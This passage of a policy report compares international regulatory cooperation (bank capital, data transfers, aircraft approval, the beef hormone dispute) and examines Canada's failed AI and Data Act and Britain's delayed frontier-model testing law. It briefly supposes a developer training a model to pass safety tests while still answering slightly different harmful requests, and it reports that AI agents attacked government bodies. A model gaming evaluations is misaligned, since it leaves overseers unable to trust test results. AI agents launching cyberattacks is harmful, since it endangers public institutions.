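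EASA already had the legal power to refuse approval before the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX* notes that the FAA's decisions bind only airlines under its jurisdiction. The crashes changed how much of the FAA's work EASA would accept without its own review. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the foreign experts' findings a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy among regulators.

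It is less clear that a fuller European review in 2017 would have prevented the crashes. EASA looked closely at the wiring rules and at false airspeed readings that year, but its later investigation found serious problems in both areas. A second review helps only if the reviewers have the right information and ask the right questions.

### Food safety and the hormones dispute

Common food standards usually come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international body that publishes them as recommendations. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food and health measures, a national rule that follows the international standard in full is presumed lawful, as under the treaty on technical barriers to trade. A country that adopts only part of a Codex standard loses the presumption, but a trading partner that complains must still make the initial case against its rule. A country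 may also choose a higher level of protection if a risk assessment supports its rule.

A dispute over beef settled much of this. American farmers give cattle hormones so that they grow faster on less feed. The EU banned meat from such cattle, whether domestic or imported, with full effect from January 1989. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*, European consumers worried about their health, but many European farmers also feared cheap American beef. The ban could therefore serve both safety and protectionism, which is why trade law requires evidence.

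In 1997, a WTO panel ruled for the United States, deciding that national measures had to reflect the same level of protection as the Codex standards unless a country qualified for an exception. The WTO Appellate Body rejected this interpretation in its 1998 *EC Hormones* ruling. It held that the panel's interpretation would turn voluntary recommendations into binding rules, and that choosing a higher level of protection is a right in itself and not an exception.

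The EU still lost, because it had no suitable risk assessment. The appeal judges said that a country may use someone else's assessment, need not put a number on the risk, and may rely on qualified scientists who disagree with the majority. But the assessment must reasonably support the particular rule. Several of the studies the EU submitted had concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers used them properly. Others showed that hormones can cause cancer in general, but did not examine the residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert suggested a risk from the meat, but he had not studied the residues himself.

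The EU kept the ban anyway. From July 1999 the United States imposed 100 percent tariffs on up to $116.8 million a year of European foods such as Roquefort cheese and truffles. Canada retaliated too, for C$11.3 million according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. Meanwhile the EU commissioned seventeen studies, and in 2003 it made the ban on one hormone permanent and the bans on the other five provisional. A second appeal ruling in 2008 allowed both the EU's ban and the American tariffs to continue.

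The two sides settled in 2009 without changing the rule. The EU opened a duty-free quota for beef from cattle raised without the hormones, and the United States suspended its tariffs. When other exporters filled most of the quota, the EU reserved 35,000 of its 45,000 tonnes for American beef, EUbusiness reported. Britain made a similar bargain after leaving the EU. NFU's *US reciprocal beef quota in place for 2026* describes a new British quota of 13,000 tonnes for American beef, which must also be hormone-free.

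The ban has lasted for more than thirty-five years. In trade talks with the United States in 2025, the Commission agreed to simplify requirements for health certificates but called its food standards a "clear red line", according to Food Safety News' *EU protects food standards in agreement with U.S* (2025). Whether the ban makes anyone safer is disputed, and the United States maintains that the scientific consensus is against it. But trade pressure clearly did not force the EU down to the international standard, even though the EU was penalized for keeping its stricter rule.

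### What decided the direction

| Case | Could a country demand more than the common rule or the foreign approval? | Who checked compliance? | Effect on protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Yes, freely | Each bank's national supervisor | Stronger at weak banks, then partly undone by workarounds |
| EU data in Japan | Yes, as a condition of access | Japan, with reviews by the EU | Stronger, but only for Europeans' data |
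| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes, but EASA relied heavily on the FAA | The FAA, which delegated much of the work to Boeing | Too weak until the crashes, then stronger |
| Hormones in beef | Yes, with a risk assessment | The EU, using certificates for hormone-free beef | Unchanged, at the cost of American and Canadian tariffs |

None of the four agreements set a ceiling, which helps to explain why none of them forced a strict country to lower its written rule. The hormones case came closest, because the first panel's interpretation would have made a Codex standard work much like a ceiling with a narrow exception. The appeal judges made it easier for countries to exceed the standard, although the text of the treaty stayed the same. The value of a promise that countries may exceed a common rule therefore depends on what has to be proved and who has to prove it.

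Countries that exceed a standard also have to be able to afford any retaliatory tariffs. The EU could absorb tariffs on $116.8 million of exports a year. A small country that sells most of its exports to the complaining partner might have dropped the same ban within months, or never adopted it. The right to exceed a standard therefore protects large economies better in practice, even though small ones have the same right on paper.

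A country willing to close its large market can also use that threat to push other countries' rules in either direction. The EU used access to European data to obtain stricter rules in Japan, while the United States used access to American shoppers to press for a weaker rule on beef. This pressure worked only when the other side wanted access more than it wanted to keep its rule. The Basel committee avoided much of this problem because most of the leading banking countries were members. They formed the kind of club that Drezner credits with tightening financial rules a decade later.

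Trust in the partner's enforcement matters most when one country relies on another's approval. Japan's additional rules work only as well as Japan enforces them, and a Basel ratio is only as reliable as the supervisor who checks the bank's books. In aviation, the FAA's partners trusted it because of a good safety record and did not see that its oversight had weakened. A right to check the partner's work and withdraw acceptance helps only if the country uses it before something goes wrong.

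### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Above all, the four older agreements had something fairly definite to measure. Once the Basel members had agreed on the risk weights, calculating a bank's capital ratio was mostly arithmetic. Laboratories can test beef for hormone residues, and aviation engineers can learn from decades of accident investigations. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* that companies are deploying AI systems at scale while basic questions about definitions, measurement and safety procedures remain open. No agreed test shows that a frontier model is safe enough to release, so it is hard to say what the AI equivalent of Basel's 8 percent minimum would be.

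Countries could still pick a test and set a passing score. But developers might then do what the banks did, and meet the number without reducing the danger it is meant to measure. For instance, a developer could train a model to refuse the exact kinds of request in the test, while the model still answered slightly different ones. A general duty to evaluate risks is harder to game in this way, but easier to satisfy with a superficial evaluation.

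Unsettled methods would also make it harder to justify going further than a common standard. The food agreement doesn't cover AI, but if a future AI agreement copied its approach, a government that wanted stricter rules would need evidence about the specific risk. General research showing that AI can help criminals might fall short, as the general cancer studies did. The appeal judges' willingness to accept respectable minority opinion, particularly where lives are at stake, would help such a government, but a small ministry without its own evaluators would still struggle to assemble the case.

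Accepting another country's approval would be riskier for AI models than it is for aircraft. Aviation has detailed common standards and experienced authorities, and the 737 MAX still went wrong. That failure was obvious, and the FAA grounded the aircraft in the United States three days after the second crash. A dangerous AI model might cause harm that nobody traces back to it, and no authority can recall a model once people have downloaded copies. Developers also update models far more often than manufacturers redesign aircraft, so an approval could soon apply to a version that nobody uses.

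Most AI importers have a weaker bargaining position too. Every Basel member had its own banks to regulate, so each gave up some freedom in return for the others doing the same. A country without a frontier developer cannot offer that concession, and few of these countries have a market as large as the EU's.

Faveri and colleagues see unsettled methods as a reason to cooperate early, before countries build incompatible systems. They cite the telegraph convention of 1865, in which twenty nations agreed on standards while the networks were still growing. But they also describe a case in which governments fixed the details too soon. In 2007 the EU adopted common rules for environmental data that suited static datasets but later clashed with sensors that report continuously, and the Netherlands had to develop costly software to connect its air quality systems.

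A common AI test adopted in 2026 could become outdated in the same way, and probably faster. A country that noticed the problem could add a better test of its own if the common test were only a minimum requirement. But it would first have to persuade its partners if the agreement barred stricter tests or required countries to accept any model that passed the common one. Faveri and colleagues recommend that AI agreements rely on verification instead of goodwill. For an importing country, that could mean generally accepting a partner's test results but repeating a sample of the tests.

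## Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada promised an AI law that would fit those of its trading partners but never passed it. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. *Comparison of key provisions in Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Hearn and Young, 2022) quotes the Act's two purposes, which were to set common requirements for AI systems across the country and to prohibit conduct that may cause serious harm. The bill died in January 2025, while a House of Commons committee was still working on it. By then ministers, technology companies and campaign groups had all asked for alignment with other countries, but they meant quite different things by it.

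### What the bill required and what it left open

Most of the bill's duties applied to "high-impact" AI systems. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, whoever was responsible for such a system had to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output, and publish a plain-language description of the system. According to the Government of Canada's March 2023 guide to the bill, *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, a firm would have to tell the minister if its system caused material harm or was likely to. The minister could demand records, order an independent audit, and order a firm to stop using a system that posed a risk of imminent harm. The bill also created three crimes, one of which was releasing a system while knowing it was likely to cause serious harm, if the system then caused such harm.

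However, the bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, along with the specific measures firms had to take and a system of administrative fines. The government expected the regulations to take two years from the bill's passage, with six months for consultation, twelve for drafting, three for consultation on the drafts and three for bringing them into force. No firm would have had to comply before 2025, and even then officials planned to start with education and voluntary compliance. The bill was binding and included real enforcement powers, but nobody could yet tell whom it covered or whether its requirements were stricter than those in the EU's proposal.

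The government presented this openness partly as a way to achieve interoperability. Defining high-impact systems later, in regulations, would let it align the definition with foreign frameworks such as the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft. It said the bill also reflected the OECD's AI principles and the risk-management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. It argued that Canadian firms would benefit because other countries could recognize them as meeting robust standards.

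Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer and persistent critic of the bill, replied that it was inaccurate to describe the bill as in line with the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, because their approaches were dramatically different. The EU prescribed duties for defined categories of AI, the American federal approach was voluntary, and the United Kingdom relied on its existing regulators. Sookman was right that one law could not copy all three, but following the strictest would usually have satisfied the others. The Canadian government never said which partner it would follow if they disagreed.

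Sookman also complained that Parliament would be approving a shell. He compared the bill to an income tax law that let the revenue minister decide later who pays tax and what counts as income.

### The amendments of November 2023

François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, filled in much of the shell on 28 November 2023. The draft amendments from his ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), listed seven classes of high-impact use:

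- decisions about employment
- decisions about who receives a service, at what price and in what order
- biometric identification, and the analysis of people's behaviour or state of mind
- the moderation and ranking of online content
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- police work

The cabinet could add or remove classes by regulation, after considering how severe and widespread the harm might be.

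The amendments also added separate duties for general-purpose systems. Before releasing one in Canada, a developer would have to assess the harm that foreseeable uses could cause, take measures against it, and test whether the measures worked. An outside assessor would check the developer's compliance. After release, whoever ran the system would have to shut it down if it caused serious harm or if its safeguards against it were failing, and could restart it only with improved safeguards. Any AI system that a person might mistake for a human would also have to identify itself as AI.

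Enforcement became stronger too. An AI and Data Commissioner could audit a company if there were reasonable grounds to believe it had broken the law or was likely to. The commissioner could enter the company's offices, copy its data and test its models.

The ministry described alignment as "crucial for ensuring interoperability with major trading partners", and it named the foreign model behind several changes.

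| Amendment | Foreign model | What it would have changed | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New definition of an AI system | OECD | Covers a system whatever technique or data its developer used | Probably somewhat broader |
| Section 5.1 | EU AI Act | Duties apply once a firm puts a system on the market or into use, not during research and development | Narrower |
| Sections 8.1 and 10.2 | EU AI Act | A substantially changed system counts as a new one, and whoever controls the change is responsible | Clearer, and stricter for firms that modify systems |
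| Section 12 | EU AI Act | Firms must keep a written framework of staff roles, risk policies and training | Additional |

Alignment with the EU thus loosened one part of the bill and tightened others. Section 5.1 matters most for frontier models, because it would probably have left much of a developer's internal use of unreleased models outside the law's scope. Section 12 added work for firms, although they could scale it to their size and the risk.

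The ministry justified the heaviest new burden, on general-purpose systems, by citing the risks of systems that operate on a very large scale, such as undetectable synthetic content. It did not cite a foreign law. Pressure for interoperability can't explain why the bill became stricter for these systems.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the bill now differed from the EU AI Act. *The Canadian AIDA and the EU AI Act* (2024) described the two laws as increasingly aligned, with some remaining differences that could cause problems for anyone who overlooked them. Sookman (2023), in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0*, argued that the new duties on general-purpose systems went beyond European and American rules. He also objected that a system could count as high-impact without meeting any minimum level of harm, and that the government did not have to consider trade or innovation before adding a class of high-impact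 systems.

Some of the complaints were exaggerated. Research Money's *Federal legislation to protect Canadians against AI harms could stifle innovation* reported the objection that a company would need a third-party audit every time it changed its model. Under section 8.1, a change triggered another outside assessment only if it made a general-purpose system count as new, for instance by creating different risks or weakening the safeguards. But a change that made the published description inaccurate also counted, and developers who update their models every few weeks might have met that condition often. The ministry had added this rule to match the EU.

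### What the technology companies asked for

On 7 February 2024, ten weeks after the amendments, representatives of Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft testified in Ottawa. The transcript (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 109*, 2024) shows that none of the four opposed regulation outright. Each objected to particular provisions and named foreign rules or international standards that it said Canada should match. The last column of the table compares those rules and standards, as they stood at the time, with the amended bill.

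| Company | Provision attacked | Reference point | Effect of matching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Ambiguous definition of high-impact uses; criminal penalties | The decentralized approaches of the US, UK, Japan and Australia; technical standards | Lower, because existing regulators would have replaced a general AI law; unclear for the standards |
| Google | No minimum level of harm; penalties for a likely breach | Britain's reliance on existing regulators; technical standards | Lower under the British approach; unclear for the standards |
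| Meta | Online content as a high-impact use; duties on general-purpose systems; audits and remote access | The Hiroshima process, White House commitments and OECD work; the US and UK on audits; the EU as an upper limit | Lower, mostly by replacing binding duties with voluntary ones |
| Microsoft | Similar duties for low-risk and high-risk systems; criminal penalties | The EU, UK, US and Japan | Lower on the points it raised; higher on others if Canada had matched the EU in full |

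Amanda Craig of Microsoft offered the committee a comparison by the law firm Osler that listed 11 examples of the Canadian bill going further than the EU's Act. She argued that going further would not necessarily protect Canadians better, because firms would spend money assessing harmless systems. That can be true of a requirement that catches no additional harms. But Craig did not go through the 11 examples at the hearing, so the committee could not tell from her testimony which were useless and which would have prevented harm.

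Canada's bill was stricter than the EU's rules on some points, but the EU's rules were stricter on others. The EU bans some uses of AI and regulates public authorities as well as companies, whereas the Canadian bill had no comparable list of banned uses and did not cover the government's own use of AI. Microsoft wanted Canada's rules to be interoperable with the EU's, but it did not ask Canada to match the EU on either of these points.

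Some of the companies' examples were better than others. Nicole Foster of Amazon asked whether autocorrect would count as high-impact AI if a police officer used it to fill in a traffic ticket. It might have, because one of the draft's seven classes covered any AI that assists the police in their duties. Craig said a restaurant chain's AI system for managing inventory would face the same requirements as facial recognition. But a tool built only for inventory fits none of the seven classes, and it doesn't meet the draft's definition of a general-purpose system because its developer did not design it for many fields. Craig's complaint makes more sense for basic image-recognition software that thousands of businesses adapt to harmless uses.

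Rachel Curran of Meta wanted Canada to harmonize its duties on general-purpose systems with the G7's Hiroshima process, which had produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers a few months earlier. A firm that followed the code might have done some of the work the Canadian bill required. But the bill also required an outside assessment and let the authorities audit a company or order it to withdraw a system. Replacing these duties with a voluntary code would have removed their legal force, even if the remaining text had covered the same risks. Canada had helped write the code, and because the code was voluntary, members were free to make its contents compulsory at home.

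Curran also called the commissioner's power to access companies' data remotely "unprecedented in liberal democracies" and said that it ignored privacy. But the draft required the commissioner to have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, to enter a non-public system only with the owner's knowledge, and to leave when the audit no longer required access. The EU's AI Office now has similar powers, so Canada's would not have been unique for long.

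The witnesses also described Canada as an outlier on fines. A Conservative member, Brad Vis, asked whether they knew of any other AI law with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's global revenue, and none did. Yet the EU's AI Act, on which negotiators had reached a political agreement two months earlier, allows fines of up to 7 percent for banned uses, though only 3 percent for most other breaches.

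Meta came closest to a threat when Curran said that the company could afford to comply, but that "maybe" some products would not launch in Canada, a relatively small market. She described the EU's rules as the benchmark and said that Canada should at the very least not exceed them. This in effect asked Canada to treat the EU's law as an upper limit, which the EU itself had not requested.

### How to match laws that do not exist

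Rick Perkins, another Conservative, asked how Canada could be interoperable with other countries when they had no AI legislation. Curran answered that the original bill had been general enough for Canada to settle the details later, to match whatever its partners agreed. She said the minister's amendments took positions on questions that the G7 and the OECD were still discussing, and might "box Canada into" a framework that nobody else adopted. Foster suggested that the law refer to international technical standards, several of which were due within months.

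Curran's answer is coherent, but it put the government in a difficult position. Critics such as Sookman had attacked the original bill for leaving nearly everything to regulation, and Perkins made the same complaint at the hearing. When Champagne responded by writing the definitions into the bill, Meta objected that they came too early. Leaving the bill vague would have let Canada match any future foreign rule, but it gave Parliament little to approve, and adding detail risked conflict with rules that other governments had yet to write.

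Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois suspected that the companies' approach was a clever way of avoiding regulation. The companies had said Canada needed rules and mostly agreed that it should act quickly, but they wanted to address several problems through other laws, on elections, copyright, crime and health. Garon asked for a list of every statute Parliament would have to change. Foster denied that the companies wanted no regulation, said some existing laws might already be sufficient, and called the list "a significant undertaking".

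When asked whether they had adopted Canada's voluntary code for generative AI, all four companies pointed to the White House commitments or the G7 code instead. Meta said that it had asked to join the Canadian code and that officials had told it the code was only for Canadian companies. The companies thus preferred a single international text even for promises that no authority could enforce, which suggests that their support for interoperability was partly sincere. But they made the same argument about Canada's planned 3 percent digital services tax. Foster and Curran said that they objected to the tax mainly because it was out of step with other countries, and the other two companies also preferred an international solution. A company loses little by asking a government to wait for other countries if it expects the wait to be long. Brian Masse of the New Democrats pointed out that members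 of the US Congress, after lobbying by these companies, were urging Canadian politicians to oppose the tax.

### The Chamber of Commerce and the settled framework

A week later, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business association, argued more openly for waiting. Its *Recommendation for further AIDA consultations with industry to refine the legislation* (2024) told the committee that Canada should adopt its approach "once a settled international AI governance framework is established", and mentioned the Hiroshima process and a United Nations advisory body as work in progress. The Chamber described the privacy parts of Bill C-27 as ready to proceed and wanted Parliament to consider separating the AI part from them. In November 2023, before the full text of the amendments appeared, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2023) had called Champagne's plans a step forward.

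The Canadian Chamber of Commerce compared the bill with different jurisdictions depending on its argument. In February it warned that the EU's approach, which it said the bill was trying to emulate, had been criticised as inflexible, and contrasted it with the lighter methods of the US, UK, Japan and Australia. On 1 March it used the EU as the standard, complaining that the Canadian definition of high-impact AI was "materially broader" than the EU's definition of high-risk AI (Canadian Chamber of Commerce, 2024). Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, made the same complaint to the committee in almost identical words. Canadian businesses as well as American ones made this demand, and the Canadian businesses appear to have coordinated it.

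Sookman (2024) also favoured waiting, writing that the wisest choice for Canada was a "wait-and-see approach" that followed powerful trading partners such as the United States and the United Kingdom. This would work if one of them moved first, but the American federal approach was largely voluntary, and Foster had told the committee that Britain was itself waiting to legislate. If every country waits for its partners, none of them produces a framework for the others to follow. In June 2026, more than two years after the Chamber's letter, Sookman told the same committee that there was still no consensus on what an AI bill should look like.

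Some opponents of the bill raised objections that did not depend on interoperability and would apply even if every other country had the same law. In its *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee* (2024), ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, preferred strengthening existing laws and worried that only 3.1 percent of Canadian businesses had adopted AI. Michael Fekete, a technology partner at Osler, warned in Future of Good's *A race to regulate* that the cost of compliance could discourage adoption.

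### Who wanted Canada to match stricter rules

Other groups cited the EU's Act to ask for more regulation. *Planned Obsolescence*, a paper from CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argued that Canada should follow the European approach by making its bill more prescriptive, and that the law should also cover the public sector. The paper drew further recommendations from three criticisms of the EU's Act. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, cited the Act to ask for an outright ban on unacceptable uses such as facial recognition in public places.

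Microsoft and Cohere cited a foreign law where it was narrower than the Canadian bill, while the campaigners CIPPIC and OpenMedia cited the same law where it was stricter. Each change they proposed would have made the two laws more interoperable in some respect by reducing a difference between them. Canada would have had to narrow its definition of high-impact AI, ban some uses and regulate its own government to accept them all.

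In Canada, then, which foreign law the government used as a reference mattered less than which provisions it chose to match. A government could guard against selective comparisons by reviewing the whole foreign law and publishing where its own rules are stricter and where they are weaker. Champagne's ministry did part of this by naming the foreign models behind its amendments, but it did not explain why it had left out the EU's bans.

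### Why the bill died

The immediate cause of the bill's failure was prorogation, which ends a session of Parliament and all government bills that have not passed. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament the same day. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, later told the committee that the AI Act had failed along with Bill C-27, according to openparliament.ca, a website that publishes the parliamentary record. Prorogation had nothing to do with interoperability and would have ended any government bill still in committee, however popular.

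This doesn't explain why the bill was still pending after two and a half years. Late in 2024, JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker* recorded doubts that it would pass and calls to separate the AI part from the rest of the bill.

Poor consultation may well be the explanation. All four technology companies said the government had not consulted them before introducing the bill. Champagne said about 300 meetings followed the bill's introduction, but Perkins said most were with academics and think tanks. The Chamber complained that the committee had scheduled only five hearings on the AI part after the amendments, and only one with businesses. Even a witness who wanted AI rules conceded that the process had been problematic and that the public needed more of a say, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

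Vague drafting made this worse. The original text defined so little that Champagne had to supply the main definitions seventeen months after introducing the bill. Osler's *Key features and implications of ISED's sweeping amendments* treated the amendments as a major change to the original scheme. Many witnesses who had already testified had no chance to comment on them.

Interoperability contributed to both problems but was not the main cause of either. The government had left the definitions open partly so that they could match foreign rules, which made the bill vague. Once it filled them in, businesses cited differences from other countries' plans as a reason for more hearings. But a government can write a vague bill or consult too few people with no foreign partner in mind.

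There is little sign of regulatory chill before January 2025. Champagne told the committee that it was "pivotal" to pass the bill at once and that uncertainty about the rules would make Canada less attractive to investors. The companies asked for a delay, but the minister did not agree.

The government's next steps suggest some reluctance to regulate AI. In June 2026 it introduced a new privacy bill, but it had not brought back the AI Act by then. Prorogation can't explain the difference, since it ended both halves of Bill C-27 on the same day. Part of the explanation may be the Chamber's 2024 view that the privacy half was ready and the AI half was not. A new prime minister, Mark Carney, had also taken office, with a stronger interest in getting businesses to use AI. The lack of a settled foreign model could be a third reason, but the evidence doesn't show how much weight the government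 gave to any of them.

### "AI for All"

Carney and Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, launched the national strategy "AI for All" on 4 June 2026. Solomon described it to members of Parliament eleven days later, as recorded in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 045* (2026). The strategy's three principles are trust, opportunity and sovereign control. It aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from about 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034, and to double the Canadian AI Safety Institute's budget. A Conservative member put the institute's share at $50 million of the $2.3 billion committed.

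Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc Québécois asked whether a bill like the old AI Act would accompany the strategy. Solomon replied with the strategy's targets for jobs and adoption. When Ste-Marie pressed him on oversight, Solomon pointed to two other bills. One, on social media, would restrict access for children under 16 and cover AI chatbots. The other, the new privacy bill, requires transparency when a computer makes a decision about someone's mortgage or job.

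These bills restore a few parts of the old Act, which would have covered automated decisions about jobs and loans in its first two classes and required chatbots to identify themselves. The government proposed both bills without waiting for an international framework, so its wish to match other countries has not stopped all regulation of AI. But the rules concern how companies treat users and their data, which companies can vary by country fairly cheaply. As Solomon described them, neither bill would restore the duty to test a general-purpose model before release.

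Solomon defended this by telling the committee that Canada could let others "set the rules, and we'll have to follow them", or could build its own AI and write its own rules. He did not present it as a way to match Canada's partners. The strategy aims to reduce dependence on foreign companies by building Canadian computing capacity, but the government still relies on them for the strongest models. Solomon reassured members worried about cyberattacks that Canada had access to Anthropic's Mythos through the company's programme for selected organizations.

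Sookman's testimony two weeks earlier shows how the argument for interoperability can support new rules when a partner has already adopted them. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 041* (2026), he said that unique Canadian requirements would slow the arrival of AI products, and that contract negotiations had sometimes stalled over who bore the risk under laws such as the proposed AI Act. He still opposed a general AI bill. But several American states had by then passed laws on specific dangers, and he thought many of them would be useful in Canada. They would not unduly burden AI companies, he said, "because they have to comply with them in the major market anyway". He mentioned rules on child safety, transparency and potential catastrophes.

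This is the same reasoning that spread California's car rules, and it comes from a lawyer who had spent three years warning against Canadian regulation. Following this advice could give Canada a binding rule on frontier models, which it now lacks. But Canada would get only the protections that American legislators had chosen, and would come under pressure to drop them if the states repealed their laws.

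Other proposals rely less on legislation. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, has published a case for coordination rather than new rules. Coordination may be enough where existing law already covers a harm. For example, discrimination by a hiring tool is already illegal, and the main difficulty, as the government noted in 2023, is that its victims may never find out. But coordination cannot enforce a duty that isn't in law, and the requirement to test general-purpose systems before release appeared only in Champagne's amendments.

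Carney has proposed a technology stability board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired and which coordinates financial regulators internationally but can't legally bind them. A similar body for technology could help produce the settled framework that the Chamber wanted Canada to wait for. But if Canada postpones its own rules on frontier models until the board agrees, the least willing member will set the pace, and Canada's negotiators will have no national standard to defend.

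## The United Kingdom's postponed AI law

Britain's Labour government promised an AI law in 2024 and had not introduced one by December 2026. It never published a draft, so lawyers have no text to compare with foreign laws, as they do with Canada's failed bill. The government's main proposal was to require developers of frontier models to give them to a state institute for testing. That duty is worth examining separately because ministers have given several reasons for not legislating, and few of them apply to it.

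### From a voluntary promise to a planned duty

The duty began as a promise by AI companies. Jackson (2025) reports in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* that nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed in November 2023 to submit frontier models to governments for safety tests before deployment. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), the same year. But according to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs found in 2024 that some developers had not given the institute access to their models, and it asked the next government to identify any that had refused.

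Labour won the election that July with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies building the most powerful models. The King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, repeated the intention in vaguer terms, referring only to "appropriate" legislation, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year.

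For companies that had already promised to submit their models, the law would mainly have made that promise binding. It could also have covered developers that had promised nothing. Without a draft, it is unclear how powerful a model would have had to be for the duty to apply, what the penalty for refusing would have been, or whether the institute could have blocked a model that did badly. A power to block models would have made the law much more demanding than a duty to submit them for testing.

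### The delay of February 2025

In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had put the bill off until at least the summer. The newspaper relied on anonymous Labour sources and attributed the delay to fears of a backlash from the new Trump administration, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. One senior source said there were still "no hard proposals" for the legislation. Another said a bill had been ready before Christmas, but that ministers were reluctant to introduce it because it could make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

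These two statements don't fit together well. If there were no hard proposals, the bill may simply have been late, but if a bill was ready, somebody decided to hold it back. Both sources could be right if officials had drafted a bill that ministers had not agreed to.

Other events that month made the American explanation plausible. At a summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" of AI, and Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. The government also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. Chris Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, accused the government of "siding instead with the US and Big Tech". But Holmes was promoting his own AI bill, and the articles by Computing, Lewis Silkin and Jackson all draw on the Guardian's reporting, so they don't confirm it independently.

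Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons technology committee, said it had asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether the missing bill was a response to criticism of Europe by Vance and Elon Musk. This shows that a senior member of the governing party suspected American influence, though she put it as a question.

On the record, the technology department denied that it had dropped the bill. A spokesperson told the Guardian that the government was "clear in its ambition to bring forward AI legislation". The spokesperson said the department was still refining proposals that would "incentivise innovation and investment" and would consult the public "in due course". In the remarks Jackson quotes, the spokesperson mentioned investment but not the United States.

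Even if the anonymous account is right, the pressure it describes had little to do with interoperability. The United States had no federal law on testing frontier models, so a British duty to submit models for testing could not have conflicted with one. "Aligning" with Washington meant having no such law either. A government that does this is trying to please a powerful partner, and making the two countries' rules compatible would not remove that motive.

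### Growth, investment and copyright

The government had its own reasons for caution. In January 2025 it published an AI action plan that focused on innovation and, according to Jackson, made little mention of safety. In a letter to Onwurah on 29 January, about two weeks before Vance's speech, Kyle (2025) called the plan a blueprint to "accelerate growth and improve living standards". He also mentioned steps to make AI safe, but as work already under way that the plan could build on. The change of emphasis therefore came before the American criticism in Paris, though after Trump's election.

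Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025) records a December 2025 debate on AI safety in which the minister, Kanishka Narayan, talked about new "growth zones" with more computing power for British researchers, partly because an MP had asked about growth. In later evidence published by UK Parliament, Narayan said Britain would benefit from AI only if people adopted it with trust. That is a reasonable argument for testing models, but it doesn't settle whether testing should be compulsory.

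The fear of losing investment is harder to connect to this duty. Britain's electricity prices are among the highest in the world, which already makes data centres expensive to run there, so ministers had reason to worry about adding to companies' costs. But developers would have to submit any model they sold in Britain, so they could not avoid the duty by moving abroad. It could deter investors only if it also covered development in Britain, or if they took it as a sign of more regulation to come.

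Jackson also cites a Microsoft report which found that taking five years longer to roll out AI could cost Britain more than £150 billion. The figure is a poor guide to the bill's cost, because testing a model before release might delay it by weeks, and a delay that short would cost far less.

Copyright was a separate obstacle to the bill. The government wanted to let AI companies train models on copyrighted works, and newspapers and the creative industries campaigned against it. A consultation on the plan closed the same week the AI bill's delay became public. The plan's opponents in Parliament could have tried to amend any AI bill. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill covering both safety and copyright, which meant waiting at least another year. This dispute was between British industries and their own government, so it would have slowed the bill even without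 pressure to align with trading partners.

The evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributed. American displeasure explains the timing in February 2025 fairly well, but the reports of it rest on anonymous sources. Ministers stated the growth policy openly. The copyright dispute best explains why a short bill about testing became a long, wide-ranging one.

### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Prime Minister Keir Starmer and President Trump signed the Tech Prosperity Deal in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It is a memorandum of understanding on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. It creates no legal obligations, so Parliament could have passed a testing duty without breaching it. The two governments said they would favour AI policies that encourage innovation, but also that their testing institutes would work together. Shared test methods would have made a British testing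 duty easier for American companies to comply with.

The deal still gave the United States leverage. Under its terms, the deal depended on progress on a wider trade agreement, and in December 2025 the United States suspended it, complaining that Britain was slow to remove trade barriers. Press reports named the digital services tax and food standards among the disputes. Because the deal was not binding, the United States could stop cooperating without breaking an enforceable promise.

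Reviving the deal could therefore lead Britain to give up some of its rules, even if the text never mentions them. A cut to the digital services tax in return would be easy to notice, but a quiet agreement not to introduce an AI bill would leave no repealed or amended law as evidence. The best defence of a revived deal is that Parliament would keep all its powers and that British testers gain from working with American ones. That defence is legally sound, but it doesn't address the concern that ministers might never bring the bill forward. Publishing the bill before the talks finished would make such a concession much harder to hide.

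### The October clause on cyber security

By autumn 2026 the government was also under pressure to regulate AI. AI agents built by American companies had carried out or attempted cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). In September, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

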